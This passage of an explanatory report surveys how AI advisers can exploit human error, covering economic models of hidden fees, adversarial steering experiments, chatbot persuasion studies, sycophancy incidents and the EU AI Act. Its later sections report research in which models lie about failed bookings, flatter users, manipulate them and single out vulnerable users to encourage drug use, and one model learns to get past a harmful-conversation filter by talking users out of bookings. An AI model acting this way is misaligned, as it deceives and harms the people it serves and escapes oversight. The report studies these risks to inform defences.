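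Even the commission-seeking adviser shares some of her interests. Suppose the confusing display also includes plan Z, which is worth 1 to her and pays the adviser nothing. Removing Z raises the adviser's expected gain from 1.10 to 1.35, because some people who would have chosen Z by mistake now choose Y. Her expected gain also rises, from 7.62 to 9.10. The adviser therefore uses the same model to protect her from Z and to push her towards Y, which is also a bad plan for her.

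If these payoffs are in euros, the adviser could sell plan Y more fairly by using the clear display and giving her €2.50 of its commission. Y would then be worth €10.50 to her, and she would choose it 73 per cent of the time. Her expected gain would be €10.37 and the adviser's €0.37, so both would do better than with the clear display alone. But the adviser would earn more than three times as much by confusing her.

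The adviser doesn't need a precise estimate of λ for any of this, because any model in which confusion makes mistakes more common would lead it to choose the same display. Accuracy becomes more valuable when a trick works on some customers and puts others off, because the seller then gains by telling the two groups apart.

### Knowing which customers make mistakes

A seller that studies a customer can learn what a product is worth to her or what she wrongly believes about it. Bar-Gill argues that personalised prices based on what people want cost them money but make the market more efficient, while prices based on beliefs that make a product look better than it is hurt consumers more and may also make the market less efficient. Bar-Gill and Sunstein, in *Algorithmic Harm*, similarly expect that algorithms will help well-informed, unbiased consumers but could seriously harm the rest.

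*Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) gives the example of a bank that charges a fee for an account and a price for each dollar of overdraft. Careful customers know how much they will overdraw, but naive customers overdraw by $2 more than they expect, perhaps because they mistime a bill, and get no value from the extra $2. A high overdraft price earns the bank more from these mistakes, but it also discourages useful overdrafts, which makes the account less attractive to everyone. The most profitable price is 2α, where α is the share of naive customers. If half the customers are naive and the bank can't tell which ones, it charges everyone $1 per dollar overdrawn. If it can tell, it charges naive customers $2 per dollar and careful customers nothing for overdrafts.

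The table applies their formulas to this case, in dollars per customer. A gain of zero means the customer is no better off than she would be without an account.

| | Bank cannot tell who is naive | Bank can tell |
|---|---|---|
| One bank: its average profit | 5.50 | 6 |
| One bank: careful customer's gain | 0 | 0 |
| One bank: naive customer's gain | −2 | −4 |
| Perfect competition: banks' profit | 0 | 0 |
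| Perfect competition: careful customer's gain | 5.50 | 5 |
| Perfect competition: naive customer's gain | 3.50 | 3 |

Competing banks use their overdraft income to attract customers, in this example by paying $2 to everyone who opens an account. Careful customers collect the bonus and avoid most of the charges. Once the banks can recognise naive customers, careful ones lose the bonus. Naive customers get a bigger bonus but also pay a higher overdraft price, which leaves them worse off overall. When banks compete, better knowledge of people's mistakes therefore hurts every customer without benefiting the banks.

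The result changes if customers overdraw more because they value the convenience. If there is only one bank and it recognises these customers, it stops charging for overdrafts and collects its money through the account fee. People no longer avoid useful overdrafts, so the total gain rises, though the bank may take all of it. Recognising these customers makes no difference when banks compete.

Heidhues and Kőszegi prove that in their model, knowing which customers are naive never makes everyone better off, though it can raise the total gain. For instance, careful phone customers may cut useful calls short to avoid going over their allowance. A company that recognises them has no reason to charge them for extra minutes, so they can finish those calls, while naive customers go on paying. Heidhues and Kőszegi think firms probably do treat naive customers differently, but acknowledge that direct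 evidence is limited.

### Why an honest competitor may not win

An honest firm can fail to win customers by exposing its rivals' tricks, even when advertising is free. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why, using the example of a hotel room that costs $100 to supply. Naive guests choose a hotel by the room price and then pay $20 for extras such as parking and phone calls. Careful guests avoid the extras by making other arrangements, an inconvenience equivalent to $10.

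Only naive guests buy the extras if the hotel charges $20 for them, but everyone does if it charges $10. The hotel earns more at the higher price when over half its guests are naive, and it then earns more by keeping that price out of its advertisements. In general, a firm earns more by hiding the price when the share of naive customers exceeds e / p̄, where e is the cost of avoiding the extras and p̄ is the most a firm can charge for them.

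Suppose 60 per cent of guests are naive. The extras bring in $12 per guest on average, so competition pushes the room price down to $88. Naive guests end up paying $108. Careful guests pay $88 plus inconvenience worth $10, for a total of $98. An honest rival that charges $100 with free extras attracts neither group, because naive guests compare its price with $88 and careful guests compare it with $98. If the rival explains the trick to naive guests, they become careful guests and still choose the $88 room. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

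An AI assistant that helped careful guests avoid the extras could encourage sellers to hide the price. If it cut the cost of avoiding the extras from $10 to $2, the formula implies that hiding the price would be profitable whenever more than a tenth of guests were naive. Such assistants would end the practice only if nearly everybody used one.

Borrowers can be naive about themselves as well as about prices. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control* (2010), borrowers overestimate how willing they will be to repay on time. A simplified example shows how a lender can profit from a tiny error. A borrower can repay €100 next month or €140 the month after. When next month comes, she will give a payment a month away only 70 per cent of the weight of one due now, so the €140 will feel like €98 and she will put off paying. But when she signs, she thinks she will give it 72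 per cent of the weight. It would then feel like €100.80, so she expects to pay on time. Her error of two percentage points costs her €40. A lender with a less accurate model might set the later payment at €150, which would feel like €105 next month, so she would pay on time.

Competition changes the form of the harm, because lenders who expect the larger payment can afford to lend more for the same apparent price. Credit then looks cheap, and the borrower takes on too much of it. She repays later, and in a more burdensome way, than she would have chosen in advance. Lenders don't have to identify the borrowers who overestimate their self-control, because they can offer everyone the same contract and those who judge it correctly will take the cheap early repayment. Underestimating one's self-control does no harm in the model.

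Customers can learn from experience, and Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that people pay fewer of these bank fees the longer they have had an account. But new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and firms invent new fees. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that chooses which product to offer a user who learns its quality only slowly. The platform uses AI to identify products that look better than they are. Users benefit from the AI if the misleading appeal fades quickly, and lose if it lasts. A wider range of products makes manipulation easier, because the platform can find more that are attractive but bad.

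### Would ignorance protect people?

If an adviser that knows nothing about human error can't exploit it, perhaps developers should keep AI systems ignorant of it. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) call for more research on safe systems that do not model people. They imagine an advanced AI system that designs public transport for a new city. Engineers test it on invented data, and its designs look good. If the system knows little about people, that is decent evidence that the designs are good, but if it models people well, it may have found designs that only look good to the engineers.

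A programming error that turns a plus sign into a minus sign could make a system built to satisfy people's wants work against them, whereas the same error in a puzzle-solving system would only make it fail at puzzles. A system that predicts people accurately also has most of what it needs to manipulate them. Inspectors may find it easier to check that a system isn't reasoning about people at all than to check that its reasoning about them is honest.

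Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that keeping a system ignorant of people would make it less useful and would be hard to do. A system that doesn't model people has trouble working out what they mean by a request, and even a transport problem reveals something about the passengers. Language models learn from human writing, so they cannot start out ignorant of people. A system trained in an artificial world would be less likely to pick up a model of people.

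An AI system can learn to exploit human error even if its designers leave error out of its design. Suppose the adviser with two plans has no theory of how people choose, but its owner lets it test each display on 1,000 buyers. It will sell plan Y to about 450 buyers with the confusing display and about 18 with the clear one. If it then uses whichever display earns more, it will exploit people as effectively as an adviser that understood them, because its sales record serves as a crude model of how they choose. To keep it from forming such a model, the owner would have to stop it from learning how buyers respond.

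Keeping an AI system ignorant of how people think makes most sense if it proves theorems or designs molecules, because it can do that work without such knowledge. But a capable enough system might learn about people quickly if it had access to information about them and a reason to study them. An adviser without this knowledge couldn't exploit people, but it couldn't protect them either. A buyer's assistant without it would also be at a disadvantage if the seller's software modeled the buyer.

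### Persuasion, nudges and manipulation

Many displays fall between clear and deliberately confusing, and these are harder to judge. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use "nudge" to mean a subtle, non-coercive influence that is meant to help people choose better. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to an operation when told it has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told it has a 10 per cent fatality rate, although the two mean the same thing. A surgeon who thinks the operation is best could nudge patients towards it by mentioning only the survival rate.

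Defenders of nudges point out that a surgeon has to describe an operation to the patient somehow. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) replies that a man on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the train door. Similarly, an AI adviser that has to list one of two plans first will have some influence either way, but it still has to justify the order it chooses.

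Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. One prominent account defines manipulation as hidden influence, which would cover the confusing display if the buyer did not notice its effect on her. But guilt trips and nagging are also manipulative, and they are usually obvious. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) therefore treats covertness as a good but imperfect sign of manipulation. Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery, meaning getting someone to form a false belief, an inappropriate emotion or some other faulty state of mind. This definition covers guilt trips but fits nagging less well, since nagging seems more like pressure that falls short of coercion. Shlomo Cohen argues that no definition will fit every case, and that influence is manipulative to the degree that it resembles clear examples.

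Michael Klenk's account of manipulation may be the easiest to apply to software. He regards manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which influencers disregard whether their methods show people any reason to do what the influencers want. A software adviser that picks whichever display earns the most commission is negligent in this way, even if nobody intended it to confuse people. Whether the software or the company that runs it is responsible for the negligence is a separate question.

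Manipulation also differs from exploitation in that it can benefit the person. If the adviser scares the buyer away from plan Y with an exaggerated story, the buyer gets the better plan. Many people would still object to the method, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. A system's expected-value calculation leaves out this objection unless its designers include it.

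### When the system changes what a person wants

So far, the buyer's payoffs of 10 and 8 have stayed fixed whatever the adviser did. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can change what people want. In one example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it for fast food. If its developers trained it to maximize her eventual satisfaction, it might find that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the first request.

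In one formal model, the system's actions can change what a person wants, θ, and so change the value of later actions. For example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so the first one counts as −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and each one after that counts as +100. Over three steps the total is +100 if each step is scored by what Bob wants at the time. A system that maximizes this total will convert him because it correctly predicts how his wants will change.

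Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards that a system could use instead, and find a flaw in each. Relying on what a person originally wanted can also go wrong. In another example, which they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it.

| What the system aims for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by her wants at that moment | It converts Bob |
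| Satisfaction judged by her final wants | It can ignore every earlier objection |
| Satisfaction judged by her original wants | It can stop her from changing her mind, or push Derek into poetry |
| Satisfaction judged by the wants she would have had without the system | It gives up on helping her improve on them, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| Satisfaction at each moment, without affecting how her wants develop | It can often do little or nothing |
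| Satisfaction in the next moment only | It can favour clickbait, which costs it her trust later |
| Satisfaction judged by wants the designers consider right | The designers have to choose, and may choose badly |
| Only what all her possible selves find at least as good as inaction | In cases like Bob's, it can do nothing |

Existing recommender systems that maximize clicks over time are close to the first row. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that they may also gain from making their users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to keep engaged. Standard training from human feedback is close to the second row, because raters judge an answer after reading it, and a model can get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

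Carroll and colleagues doubt that any standard is right for every case, but they are cautiously optimistic. People help friends whose wants change, usually in ways that both find acceptable, without a theory of how to do it. An adviser paid by commission has less reason than a friend to be careful. If it could persuade the buyer to prefer plan Y to plan X, it would earn its commission of 3 almost every time, and she would say in a survey that she was happy with her choice.

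## How far can AI systems steer people against their interests?

The commission-seeking adviser could, in theory, raise sales of the worse phone plan from 2 to 45 per cent by choosing a confusing display. Since 2020, researchers have tested how far AI systems can steer real people towards choices that someone else has picked. The effects are often large, but participants seldom stood to lose more than a dollar or two. Records from assistants in everyday use include serious losses, but they don't show how many the assistants caused.

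### Two squares with equal rewards

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a system that learns from records of ordinary behaviour how to steer people. Its first part is a human model, a small neural network that uses a person's past choices and their results to predict the probability of each choice she might make next. The researchers trained it on people doing a task under normal conditions. The second part, which they call the adversary, controls some feature of the task, such as when a choice earns a reward. Training the adversary on people would have taken far too long, so the researchers trained it on the human model, where it learned which moves pushed the model's choices towards a target. They then tested it on new people.

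In the first task, people repeatedly chose between a square on the left of the screen and one on the right, earning either a cent or nothing each time. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. Its goal was to make people favour one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The human model came from the records of 484 people in an earlier study. When 157 new people played against the adversary, they chose the target square 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if equal rewards led to equal choices.

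Simulated games show how the adversary did this. It began with a run of rewards on the target square. Once the player had settled there, it assigned the other square's rewards to moments when the player was unlikely to press it, so those rewards were never seen. It then rewarded the target only occasionally, which was enough to keep the player there and saved rewards for later. If the player strayed, it rewarded the target more often until they came back. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after one unrewarded try at the other square. The adversary waited for that return and used up one of the other square's rewards while they were choosing the target.

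Favouring the target square was not in itself a mistake. Each square held 25 rewards, so pressing either one every time earned 25 cents, and even a perfect guesser would have earned no more than 50 cents. The task therefore measures how far the adversary could steer people, not how much money it could make them lose.

### A strategy for the wrong kind of learner

The adversary's power depended on how well its model fitted the player. The researchers trained a second adversary against Q-learning, a standard formula that estimates what each option is worth and updates the estimate after every result. They then had each adversary play the other's opponent in simulation. The table shows how often the simulated player chose the target.

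| | Simulated people | Simulated Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy trained on the model of people | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Strategy trained on the model of Q-learning | 58.1% | 73.8% |

Against simulated people, the strategy trained on them gained 26 points over an even split, while the one trained on Q-learning gained only 8, a loss of more than two thirds. Against Q-learning, the gain fell from 24 points to 5 when the strategies were swapped. The two strategies used quite different tactics. The one trained on Q-learning scattered a few rewards on the target in the first half and saved the other square's rewards until near the end, when it also rewarded the target more often. It could not exploit a habit such as alternating between the squares, because the formula it was trained on had no such habit.

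This is the most direct evidence that a more accurate human model gives a system more power to steer, but it has limits. The simulated people were the same network that the first strategy had practised on, which favours that strategy. With real people it gained 20 points instead of 26, and Dezfouli and colleagues did not try the other strategy on them. The comparison is also between two very different kinds of learner, so it doesn't show how much more power a slightly more accurate model would give.

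### More slips, and two uses of one human model

In the second task, people watched 350 shapes appear one at a time. They had to press the space bar for a common shape and hold back for a rare one, which made up a tenth of the total. The adversary could choose when the rare shapes appeared but not how many there were. The 139 people who faced its order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for a random order, an increase of 23 per cent. (Both figures leave out anyone with 32 errors or more.)

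The adversary could not see what any of these people did, so it relied entirely on errors that people have in common. People make more errors towards the end of the task, so it put more of the rare shapes there, but it still spread them out because a cluster would probably have kept people alert. Two extra errors in 350 is a small effect, and nobody lost pay for an error, but the adversary had very little information to use.

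The third task was a trust game of ten rounds. In each round, a person receives 20 units, worth a cent each, and sends as many as she likes to a partner. The researchers triple whatever she sends, and the partner decides how much to return. She gains only if the partner returns more than a third of the tripled amount. The adversary played the partner, and the researchers trained two versions of it on the same human model.

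The first version played 209 people and tried to earn as much as possible. It began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone sent very little at the start, it returned up to three quarters to encourage them to send more. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. The second version played 155 other people and tried to equalise the two players' total earnings. It also built trust with early repayments, but it kept sharing the proceeds, and people sent more as the game continued. The final gap in earnings was smaller than with the first version or the random partner.

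The two versions differed only in their goal. An agent that steers its partner towards a better score in a kitchen game uses the same kind of knowledge, and the trust game adds a direct comparison between selfish and fair uses of it. The losses were again small. A person who sent nothing in any round would have kept $2, so no one could lose more than that by trusting their partner.

### Explanations adjusted to change a decision

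Many AI systems advise a person who makes the final decision, and explain their advice by scoring how much each fact counted for or against it. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin tested whether a third party could change people's decisions by altering only these scores. The third party had a model of human behavior but no access to the AI system giving the advice.

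Each volunteer did one of four tasks: judging whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic. They made 15 decisions each, and saw an AI recommendation and an explanation for every one. A small neural network was trained on the decisions of between 42 and 80 people per task to predict what someone would decide, given the case, the recommendation and the explanation. Its predictions were right between 65 and 79 per cent of the time.

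A program then gradually adjusted the scores until the network predicted the decision that Li and Yin wanted. The recommendation stayed the same, and the new scores still had to support it overall. For example, if the AI recommended "over $50,000" for a woman with a degree and long working hours, the program could shift weight from her degree to a fact that readers tend to find unconvincing.

In one use, the program pushed people towards biased decisions. It steered them towards predicting high incomes for men and low incomes for women, and towards predicting that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. In the bias task, the answer it pushed depended on a text's political leaning, and in the toxicity task, on the race of the people the text attacked. Li and Yin compared the rates of false positives (wrongly saying yes) and false negatives (wrongly saying no) between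 groups. The altered explanations significantly widened the gap in false positives in the income and reoffending tasks, and the gap in false negatives in the bias task. The evidence for the toxicity task was weaker.

In the other use, the target was the best available estimate of the truth, computed by a separate method from people's unaided judgments and the AI's recommendation. Decisions became significantly more accurate in three of the four tasks. The exception was the toxicity task, where people were already right more than 80 per cent of the time and had little room to improve.

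People rated the altered explanations about the same as ordinary ones in both uses, including for usefulness, transparency and trust, which suggests they noticed nothing odd. However, each person saw only one kind of explanation and nobody asked them to look for tampering, so some might have spotted it in a side-by-side comparison.

The biased version would harm the women and defendants whom people misjudged, not the people it steered. The experiment harmed no such women or defendants, because its cases came from existing data sets. The most a volunteer could lose was a $1 bonus, paid for being right more than 85 per cent of the time. A judge who spends a day on a case has far more reason and opportunity to reconsider than the volunteers had. The results probably apply better to someone who handles hundreds of routine cases with AI advice, such as a content moderator.

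A human model can also shift the results for a group without predicting individuals very well. In the bias task, the model predicted only about two in three decisions correctly, but the explanations built with it still made decisions less fair in one use and more accurate in the other.

### A chatbot that sells books

A company that uses a leading language model doesn't need to train a separate model of human behavior, because the language model has already learned a good deal about people from text. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured the effect of instructing such a model to sell. In January and February 2026, the researchers had 2,012 regular e-book readers each choose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including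 GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers secretly marked a randomly chosen fifth of the books as sponsored.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
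| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero. If people chose at random, 20 per cent would pick a sponsored book. Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but when the chatbot was told to persuade, the share of people who picked a sponsored book was nearly three times that for the search page. With labels, the share was 55.5 per cent rather than 61.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance. All five models had similar effects.

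The chatbots praised the sponsored books and matched them to what people had said about themselves. But the conversations that ended in a sponsored choice differed from the rest more in how the chatbot treated the other books. It attached warnings to those books or described them in a flat sentence or two. Salvi and colleagues did not experimentally vary these tactics, so they can't be sure that disparaging the alternatives led people to choose the sponsored books.

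It is harder to say what people lost. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others on average. After choosing, people could swap their book for $1. About a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot and by 1 point in the search group.

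Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created real conviction, but it may be that hardly anyone cared much about their choice. The books cost $7.40 on average, and about two thirds of people preferred a dollar to the book they had just picked. Someone who would give up a book for a dollar loses little when a chatbot talks her into a different one, and has little reason to resist.

There is less evidence from real shopping. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) linked the conversations, searches and browsing of people who had agreed to be recorded for a research panel. It finds that assistants can move people who had shown no interest in a brand towards it by naming it. Such a recommendation can still be good advice. Direct evidence that deployed systems reshape what people want for commercial ends is limited, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial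 Intervention* (2026).

### Bad purchases, quarrels and investments

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested harmful options, unlike the book experiment, where the sponsored choice was not a bad one. Each of the 233 participants faced three imaginary problems, either about money or about feelings, each with one good option and three harmful ones. A person shopping for a fitness tracker, for example, could pick one that suited her needs and budget, one that cost too much, one with a low price but an expensive subscription, or one that might not exist. For a quarrel with a close friend, the harmful options included blaming oneself and avoiding the problem.

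People rated the options, discussed them with an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the assistants ran on GPT-4o. One was instructed to help. Another had the hidden goal of winning the person over to a particular harmful option, for which it was told it would score 100 points. For the emotional problems, people moved to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases with the hidden-goal assistant and 12.8 per cent with the helpful one. For the financial problems, the paper gives 62.3 against 35.8 per cent in its summary and 61.4 against 28.3 per cent in its results. In both sets of financial figures the gap is large, and so is the share of people who ended up with a harmful option after talking to the helpful assistant.

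A third assistant had the same hidden goal and a list of proven manipulation tactics, but did no better than the second. All three assistants had the results of a short personality test that each person had taken, and the two with a hidden goal were also told to reason about the person's beliefs, feelings and weak points. The test results and instructions amounted to a kind of human model. But Sabour and colleagues can't say how much either contributed, because every assistant had the test results and both hidden-goal assistants had the instructions. The participants were playing a role and had no money or friendship at risk, so they had little reason to doubt an assistant that most of them found helpful.

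*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. In the financial studies, people divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. They then talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a secret instruction to argue for one of the funds, and divided the sum again. Finally, they could stake a real bonus of about a dollar on their plan. A comparison group instead read cards that favoured one fund.

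The conversations changed more minds than the cards and led more people to stake their bonus. The effect was smaller for questions of public policy and weakest for health, where people chose between two invented food supplements. When the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, it was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing preference for a supplement. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in almost every comparison. An effect measured on one topic in one country therefore does not reliably predict the effect on other topics or in other countries.

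In the policy studies, telling the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, raised the share of its replies that contained one from 8.8 to 30.3 per cent, but did not make people significantly more likely to change their minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were, if anything, associated with less success. Together with the results for Sabour and colleagues' third assistant, this suggests that giving a model a hidden goal matters more than giving it manipulative tactics.

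Some of the measured effect may also be ordinary persuasion. Neither fund was the wrong choice, and the model argued for the steady one with some people and the risky one with others, so a person could change her mind for a good reason. Akbulut and colleagues point out that research ethics rules out causing real harm in such an experiment. The investments were fictitious, and participants had no reason to think they were risking more than the bonus.

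### What a one-dollar choice can show

The logit formula suggests that persuasion would sway fewer people if they had more to lose. Suppose persuasion makes the worse of two options feel €1 better than it is, and λ = 1. If that option is really worse by 10 cents, persuasion raises the chance of picking it from 48 to 71 per cent. If it is worse by €5, the same persuasion raises the chance from 0.7 to 1.8 per cent. An experiment in which mistakes lose people a few cents would therefore find a much larger effect, in percentage points, than one in which they lose several euros.

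However, the average loss per person moves in the opposite direction. It rises from about 2 cents in the first case to about 6 cents in the second, because the few people who are persuaded lose much more. A fraudster who reaches a million people can therefore succeed even if most of them don't believe him.

Large decisions are often hard, and Zhu and colleagues found that people choose less precisely when a game is complex. If λ falls to 0.2 for the €5 decision, the same persuasion raises the chance of a mistake from 27 to 31 per cent and costs the average person about 21 cents. A seller with more to gain can also spend more on persuasion and may talk to the same customer for months, while these experiments each lasted a single session. But people about to sign a mortgage can take time to decide and seek a second opinion, whereas Salvi and colleagues asked their participants not to look up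 the books elsewhere.

Small-stakes experiments are therefore good evidence that AI systems can steer people who have no strong reason to resist. They probably overstate how many people would follow a chatbot's advice when doing so is obviously an expensive mistake. They are a weaker guide to decisions that are both expensive and confusing, where a dishonest adviser would have the most to gain.

### Learning exploitation from a thumbs-up

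In all the experiments so far, somebody gave the system a human model to exploit or told it to persuade. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn to exploit people without either. They took Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models simulated the users, writing their messages and giving the ratings. After each round of conversations, training made highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

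The model learned different tricks for different situations. When a tool for booking trips failed and the user couldn't see the failure, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. When it acted as a therapist for users who wanted approval for taking drugs or stealing, it learned to encourage them. When users were considering something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. It also learned to agree more strongly with users' political views, even extreme ones. The first harmful answers appeared within a few rounds of training, although the model had only random variation in its own answers to learn from. The researchers saw similar changes in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

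Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy conversations with a set of users in which only 2 per cent did. Each user came with a short background description, and the descriptions of the 2 per cent suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged them to take drugs and gave sensible advice to nearly everyone else. When the researchers changed little besides a user's description, the advice changed too. The model also learned to pick out the susceptible users when their descriptions did not present them as gullible.

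Training on user ratings rewards an AI system for working out who is susceptible. Suppose that 20 users in 1,000 give a thumbs-up only for encouragement, and the other 980 only for honest advice. Giving everyone honest advice gets 980 thumbs-up, and giving everyone encouragement gets 20. A system that can tell the two groups apart gets all 1,000. It ends up with a model of people that nobody designed, as the adviser did from its sales records.

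The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in safety examples did little to stop the encouragement, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some situations, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of them instead, which is harder to catch. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the problem, and they found no difference in the model that had learned to target 2 per cent of users.

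The users in the experiment were simulated, so no real person lost anything. The researchers also decided how the susceptible users would rate each answer, and they describe the conversations about trying something harmful as unrealistic. The experiment shows what training does when some users reward harmful answers, but not how many such users exist. The researchers cite a study by Wen and colleagues as evidence that the problem also occurs outside simulations. In that study, training on human ratings led models to convince people that wrong answers were right.

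### Losses in everyday use

A few months later, a widely used product showed a milder version of the problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited the flattery.

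Nobody at OpenAI had set out to exploit anyone, and the warning signs were easy to miss. Users in a trial before the launch seemed to like the new version, so the company went ahead even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's account includes no figures for how many people followed bad advice. The episode therefore shows that ratings can help push a real product in this direction, but not how much this harmed users.

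Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such harms in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they used AI models to classify the conversations by whether they could distort what a user believed, valued or did, and whether there were signs that this had happened. About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Roughly one in 2,100 contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief and acted on it. About one in 5,600 contained signs that the user had followed Claude's advice in a way that conflicted with their own values.

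In one group of about 50 cases, users came to believe in plots against them, such as police surveillance or a huge fraud, after the assistant agreed with their suspicions. The consequences included lost money, broken relationships and legal trouble, and most of these users continued to believe in the plots. In another group of about 50 cases, people sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant had drafted, and regretted it. Some of them said "It wasn't me" afterwards.

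Claude mostly distorted users' beliefs by agreeing too readily, and seldom by making things up. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual when the conversation had moderate or severe potential for distortion. Williams and colleagues' models learned to exploit people by training on this kind of rating. Signs of actual harm were also more common among users who were in distress, relied heavily on Claude or treated it as an authority. But Sharma and colleagues don't show that Claude had learned to single these people out or that it gained anything from them.

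The rates are low, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day and the same rate applied, about 48,000 of them would show signs of a false belief that the user had acted on. The true figure could be higher, because many people who regret following an assistant's advice never come back to tell it. It could also be lower, because the AI classifiers make mistakes and some people would have done the same without the assistant. For example, a user who ends a relationship after Claude has confirmed her suspicions may have been about to end it anyway. Researchers would have to compare her with similar people who had the same suspicions but talked to a more sceptical assistant, or to nobody.

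## What could limit exploitation without losing the help?

Lawmakers and developers have begun to act on the risk that AI assistants steer people into losses, although nobody knows how many people this has happened to. The voice assistant that reminds Nora of Sam's train and the one that sells her breakfast rely on the same prediction, so removing the prediction would stop both the reminder and the sale. Most remedies therefore leave the human model in place and restrict what a system may do with it.

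### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Its first ban, Article 5(1)(a), is about manipulative techniques. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published that month, set out four conditions that must all hold:

1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
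2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A technique materially distorts behaviour only if it substantially reduces a person's ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she otherwise would not have. Nobody has to intend this. The guidelines mention systems that learn to manipulate because manipulation earns good ratings in training from human feedback. The ban could therefore cover a model like the one Williams and colleagues studied, which learned to encourage drug use among susceptible users. The ban does not cover incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

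The test of significant harm excludes much more. It covers physical, psychological and financial harm, and regulators should consider how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it can be undone and how many people it affects. But the European Commission also requires a significant effect on each individual. The adviser that sells the worse phone plan with a confusing display costs the average buyer about 86 cents. A million buyers would lose €860,000 in total, yet the ban probably wouldn't apply. It probably doesn't apply to Salvi and colleagues' book-selling chatbots either, since so little money was at stake.

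The same test allows helpful steering. In one of the guidelines' examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission considers this lawful because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit to health outweighs it.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the fines are so high, the Commission wants regulators to read the bans narrowly. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the Commission's guidelines as non-binding, so courts may interpret the bans differently.

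### Whether an ordinary mistake counts as a vulnerability

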